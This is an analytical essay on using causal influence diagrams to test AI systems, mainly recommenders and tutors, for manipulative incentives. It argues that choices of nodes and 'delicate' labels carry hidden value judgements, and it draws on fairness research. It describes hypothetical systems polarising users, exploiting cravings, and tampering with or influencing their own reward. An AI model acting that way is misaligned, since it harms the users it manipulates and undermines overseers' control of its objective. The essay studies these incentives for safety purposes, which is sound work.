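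A value judgement is easier to challenge in a written reward than in a causal diagram. If a company rewarded its system for making users more moderate, a critic could read the reward and object to it. A diagram that leaves out craving contains no stated judgement to object to, and its conclusion has the authority of a theorem. Even a list of nodes that everyone accepts today may be rejected later. Carroll and colleagues observe that people's ideas of what exists have shifted after major scientific discoveries.

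A modeller could try to avoid choosing by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues reply that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that people can ask for influence, such as a recommender that gets them to learn more mathematics. Using this rule also requires a value judgement, because it means condemning changes that people want, although that judgement is easy to see.

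Concealment comes from how people report a verdict, so a company can correct it without changing the definition. The complaint about concealment is strong if a company publishes only the words "no incentive", but much weaker if it also publishes the whole model, the baseline and the reasons for both.

### A judgement that anyone can dispute

The formal work can also expose the value judgement. Farquhar and colleagues list "graph discovery" and "moral choices" as separate difficulties for their method. Graph discovery is difficult because in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality", while the moral choice is the ethical decision about what is delicate. A designer must make that decision explicitly to use the method, because the mathematics starts by dividing the state of the world into a delicate part and an ordinary part.

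Writing methods down this way has already exposed a hidden assumption. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to choosing a delicate variable and a baseline for it. Rewarding a recommender for the clicks of the original user holds preferences at a fixed baseline. Another proposal stops a system from tampering with its reward function by scoring future outcomes with a frozen copy of that function. In each case, removing the incentive makes the system safe only if side effects on the variable are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues say nobody had previously acknowledged this assumption.

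The judgement has also changed, and the new one is probably easier to agree on. A company that rewarded a system for giving people the right political beliefs would have to say which beliefs are right, but to mark political beliefs as delicate it only has to say that a recommender should not use them as a means. People on the left and the right could accept that restriction while disagreeing completely about which beliefs are right. Some of their disagreement would return when they chose a baseline, as it did for the two engineers, but it would be about a narrower question.

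Being open about nodes is harder than being open about labels. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, 2019) used diagrams to compare proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence, showing the objective and causal assumptions of each. How much to put in each node was a modelling choice, and most of the diagrams went through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes to bring out the main dynamics. One reader objected that the diagrams for two of the proposals divided an AI system so differently that they were not comparable. The reply was that the proposals themselves differed in this way. In one, roughly, the system would somehow infer what people want from their actions, while the other gave a fairly detailed criterion for training.

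Choosing nodes to bring out the main dynamics makes sense in a diagram that explains a proposal, but it is riskier in one that tests for manipulation, because the modeller has to decide what the main dynamics are before running the test. A developer who considers craving a minor detail may in good faith leave it out for clarity, and the test then cannot flag it.

Outsiders also cannot dispute the model without access to it. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost all popular platforms use proprietary recommenders, and that the owners of a system that might manipulate people have no obvious incentive to let others examine it.

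### What facts and good practice can settle

If facts and good practice constrained the diagram tightly enough, the modeller's values would have little effect on it. Everitt and colleagues concede that their analysis requires knowing the causal relationships between variables, but say that these often follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. An engineer who programs a recommender knows what it observes and that clicks determine its reward. But a path through the user's opinion needs an arrow from posts to opinion and another from opinion to clicks, and the recommender's design does not settle whether those effects exist in the user.

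Experiments can settle some of these. *Discovering Agents* gives a procedure for deriving a diagram from interventions, and illustrates it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse goes right. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns to go left, its behaviour depends on how its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The procedure then identifies the mouse's move as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility.

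A similar experiment could separate two versions of the political-post example that look identical in the system's logs. Suppose engineers retrain the recommender in a simulation where posts no longer affect opinions, so every user stays moderate. In the main version, the political post now gets a click rate of 0.3 against 0.5 for the apolitical one, so the system switches to apolitical posts. In the by-product version, the political post still gets 0.8, so the system keeps showing it. The switch shows that the system in the main version had been relying on polarisation. However, the engineers need a simulation with the right click rates, and *Discovering Agents* assumes a well-specified procedure for measuring and setting each variable. To have such a procedure for "opinion", the engineers must first decide what counts as an opinion.

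Even the labels "decision" and "utility" can depend on which variables the modeller includes. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a learning system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their reward. A detailed diagram of this system shows two agents with different utilities, while an equally accurate diagram with fewer variables shows one agent with an incentive to influence the reward.

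*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) supports the idea of reading the diagram off the agent's own model. It proves that an agent which makes near-optimal decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. But the theorem takes the variables as given, and its main version covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the other variables on which its utility depends. This excludes a recommender that gains clicks by changing opinions. Even a complete causal model of the user would not contain the label "delicate", because that label expresses what people want from the system rather than how its environment works.

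Halpern and Hitchcock offer several criteria for choosing variables. They developed these criteria for judging what caused an event, but most also apply to causal diagrams of a recommender.

The first comes from a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. A model that includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke has to count both throws as causes. To distinguish them, the modeller must add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. In general, a modeller can settle a dispute of this kind only if the model contains a variable whose value depends on which side is right. The first diagram of the watch-time recommender fails this test because the verdict is the same for a system that satisfies tastes and one that exploits cravings, so a company accused of exploiting cravings could not use that diagram to clear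 itself.

Halpern and Hitchcock also require the values of a single variable to be mutually exclusive. A variable with the values "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" is faulty because both rocks could hit, or neither. The three-valued enjoyment node has the same fault if a video can both suit someone's taste and feed a craving. Using separate nodes for match and craving avoids this problem.

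Conversely, the values of different variables should not be logically related. Martha cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so no intervention could bring about the first without the second. This rules out separate nodes for craving and enjoyment if "enjoyment" only means that there is a match or a craving.

Another example supports separate nodes for a user's opinions before and after the recommendations. A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. With a single variable for "fire", he goes if and only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if and only if he goes, which is a contradiction. Using one variable for a fire in May and another for a fire in June removes the contradiction.

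Finally, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding variables to see whether the verdict stops changing. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it stopped, but if it keeps alternating, a lawyer could reasonably object to any one model in the series. A finding that no path runs through a node is stable under this test, since splitting the node more finely cannot create a path that a correct coarse diagram lacked. The verdict that a recommender intends to cause craving is less stable, because it disappears when the modeller adds a node for absorption and may return when the diagram covers a month of use instead of one evening.

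These criteria rule out some diagrams, including some that would suit a developer. They don't help decide whether to apply the label "delicate", because adding or removing it doesn't change any prediction about what an intervention would do.

Halpern and Hitchcock's nearest equivalent to the label is a ranking of situations by how normal they are. They need it because people judge causes differently in some cases whose equations have the same form, and no definition that uses only the equations can account for the difference. In one such case, lightning and a dropped match both occur, and either alone would have started a forest fire. It is reasonable to call both of them causes. In another, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. With the ranking,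 the antidote does not count as a cause, because showing that it made a difference would require imagining a poisoning, which is less normal than what happened.

They admit that this may give the modeller too much flexibility, since a suitable ranking can make any claim about causes false. They reply that standards of what is normal can come from statistics, moral views, the rules of institutions, or the way a heart or a spark plug is supposed to work, so people do not simply invent them. In one experiment they cite, participants read about a university department that allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens from its office. Participants were more likely to treat a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's.

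A designer could defend a delicate label in the same way, by citing a law, a professional rule or a widely held moral view. That would stop designers from choosing labels at will, but the constraint would come from other people's values rather than from facts about the system.

### The same dispute about fairness

Fairness researchers have been through a similar argument. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes how they began with definitions that compare statistics between groups. Later definitions required that an attribute such as race have no causal effect on a decision, or at least none along certain paths, which someone then has to specify.

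Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and that affects the grade. The predictor receives the student's high school and gender, which has no effect on grades in this hypothetical group. A prediction is counterfactually unfair if changing the student's race or gender would have changed it.

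Suppose that students from one school average 70 and students from another average 60. The most accurate predictor uses the school. A student who would have gone to the higher-scoring school if they had been of another race would also have received a higher prediction, so every optimal predictor is unfair with respect to race. Using gender would not make the predictions more accurate. If the university hides the school from the predictor, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, the predictor no longer has an incentive to respond to race, but it also loses the information that made it accurate.

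*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) introduced a label that can change this verdict. A "resolving variable" is one that the sensitive attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, and a path through it does not count as discrimination. The university's original predictor passes the test if the university labels the high school as resolving and fails otherwise, although the diagram and the predictions are the same in both cases. "Resolving" marks a route as allowed, the opposite of what "delicate" does, but the person seeking the verdict supplies both labels.

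The grade example therefore contains both kinds of question. Researchers could study students to find out whether gender affects their education, but no such study would show whether a student's high school is an acceptable reason for a lower prediction.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to an earlier step. Fairness diagrams often have an arrow from sex to something like the university department an applicant chooses, which treats the two as separate things, one causing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that a social category such as sex is partly made up of social facts of this kind, including which subjects people expect women to study. On this view, the relation is constitutive, not causal, and nobody can change the category while leaving everything that makes it up in place. Before drawing the diagram, the modeller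 has to say what the category consists of, which already involves questions about what fairness requires.

Earlier work on measuring discrimination contains two possible replies. In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effects of what a decision-maker perceives. For example, an experimenter can change the name on a job application without changing anyone's race. In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested treating race as a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can vary separately. Both replies let researchers use causal methods to answer narrower questions, but they leave open which of those questions matters for fairness.

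The first reply does not transfer easily to manipulation. An experimenter can edit an application because the decision-maker sees the applicant from outside. But the variables in a diagram of manipulation are parts of the user's own mind, and a researcher has no file in which to change the user's trust alone. The second reply amounts to splitting the user into finer variables, so it raises the question of granularity again. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection may also apply to some of the variables. Loyalty to a website probably consists partly in coming back to it, in which case nobody could hold a user's loyalty fixed while changing how often they visit.

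Despite these objections, researchers have built algorithms that respect path-based definitions of fairness, as Carey notes. People have to give such an algorithm the list of forbidden paths, so a definition can be useful even when the value judgement is supplied separately. This gives no reason to expect that a better definition would make that input unnecessary.

### What a modeller can do

A modeller can report the verdict under several diagrams and say what would settle each difference. The table does this for the tutoring program rewarded for students' scores on an unaided test.

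| Choice | Result of the first option | Result of the second option | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| one node for the student, or separate nodes for knowledge and dependence | incentive to change the student | incentive on knowledge, none on dependence | whether anyone can describe a change in dependence that leaves knowledge alone |
| dependence has no effect on test scores, or lowers them | no incentive on dependence | incentive to keep dependence low | an experiment with students |
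| knowledge is off limits, or is not | teaching breaks the rule | teaching is acceptable | agreement about what a tutor is for |

If every reasonable diagram leads to the same verdict, the relocation objection is weak against that verdict. If the verdicts differ, people can see which choice they need to argue about. They might disagree about a number, such as how likely the user in the political-post example was to become polarised anyway. If a company reports the threshold at which its system would switch posts, readers with different views of the natural course can work out their own verdicts.

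Some recent work partly addresses this problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* allows for more than one model of the world behind an agent's behaviour, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports its measures separately, so a reader who distrusts one can use another. Neither paper compares different causal diagrams of the user.

The modeller should also justify the labels. Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes has to be able to defend the model behind that claim, and that the opposing lawyer needs to know which attacks on it are legitimate. Farquhar and colleagues' reasons for treating a variable as hard to reward could help justify the labels, because each reason can be challenged in a different way. If the designer says that no defensible ranking of the variable's values exists, a critic can propose one. If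 the designer says that the law forbids the reward, a critic can check the law, although laws differ between countries. Carroll and colleagues note, for example, that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

Designers owe a justification for the variables they leave unmarked as well, such as loyalty in the recommender simulation.

The people whose minds the diagram represents should have a say in these value judgements. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users about their meta-preferences, their preferences about their own habits and desires. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. Asking beforehand gives some protection against a system that makes people approve of what it has done to them. The platform could also ask users, after they have changed, whether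 they approve of the change. This allows for people like Diana, who did not want the nudges to exercise but was later glad of them.

Users' answers cannot settle every label. Carroll and colleagues point out that some meta-preferences, such as a wish to use a platform less, conflict with the platform's interests, and that other meta-preferences may be unethical to respect. If a user wants help becoming more hateful, a designer may have good reason to refuse. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend outside audits and more democratic control of AI systems alongside technical work.

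Users can also help choose the nodes. The DeepMind researchers consulted experts when they drew up their list of manipulative cues, and a company could publish a list of protected variables and invite users to add to it. A user who complains that they cannot stop watching videos they do not like gives the modeller a reason to give craving and enjoyment separate nodes.
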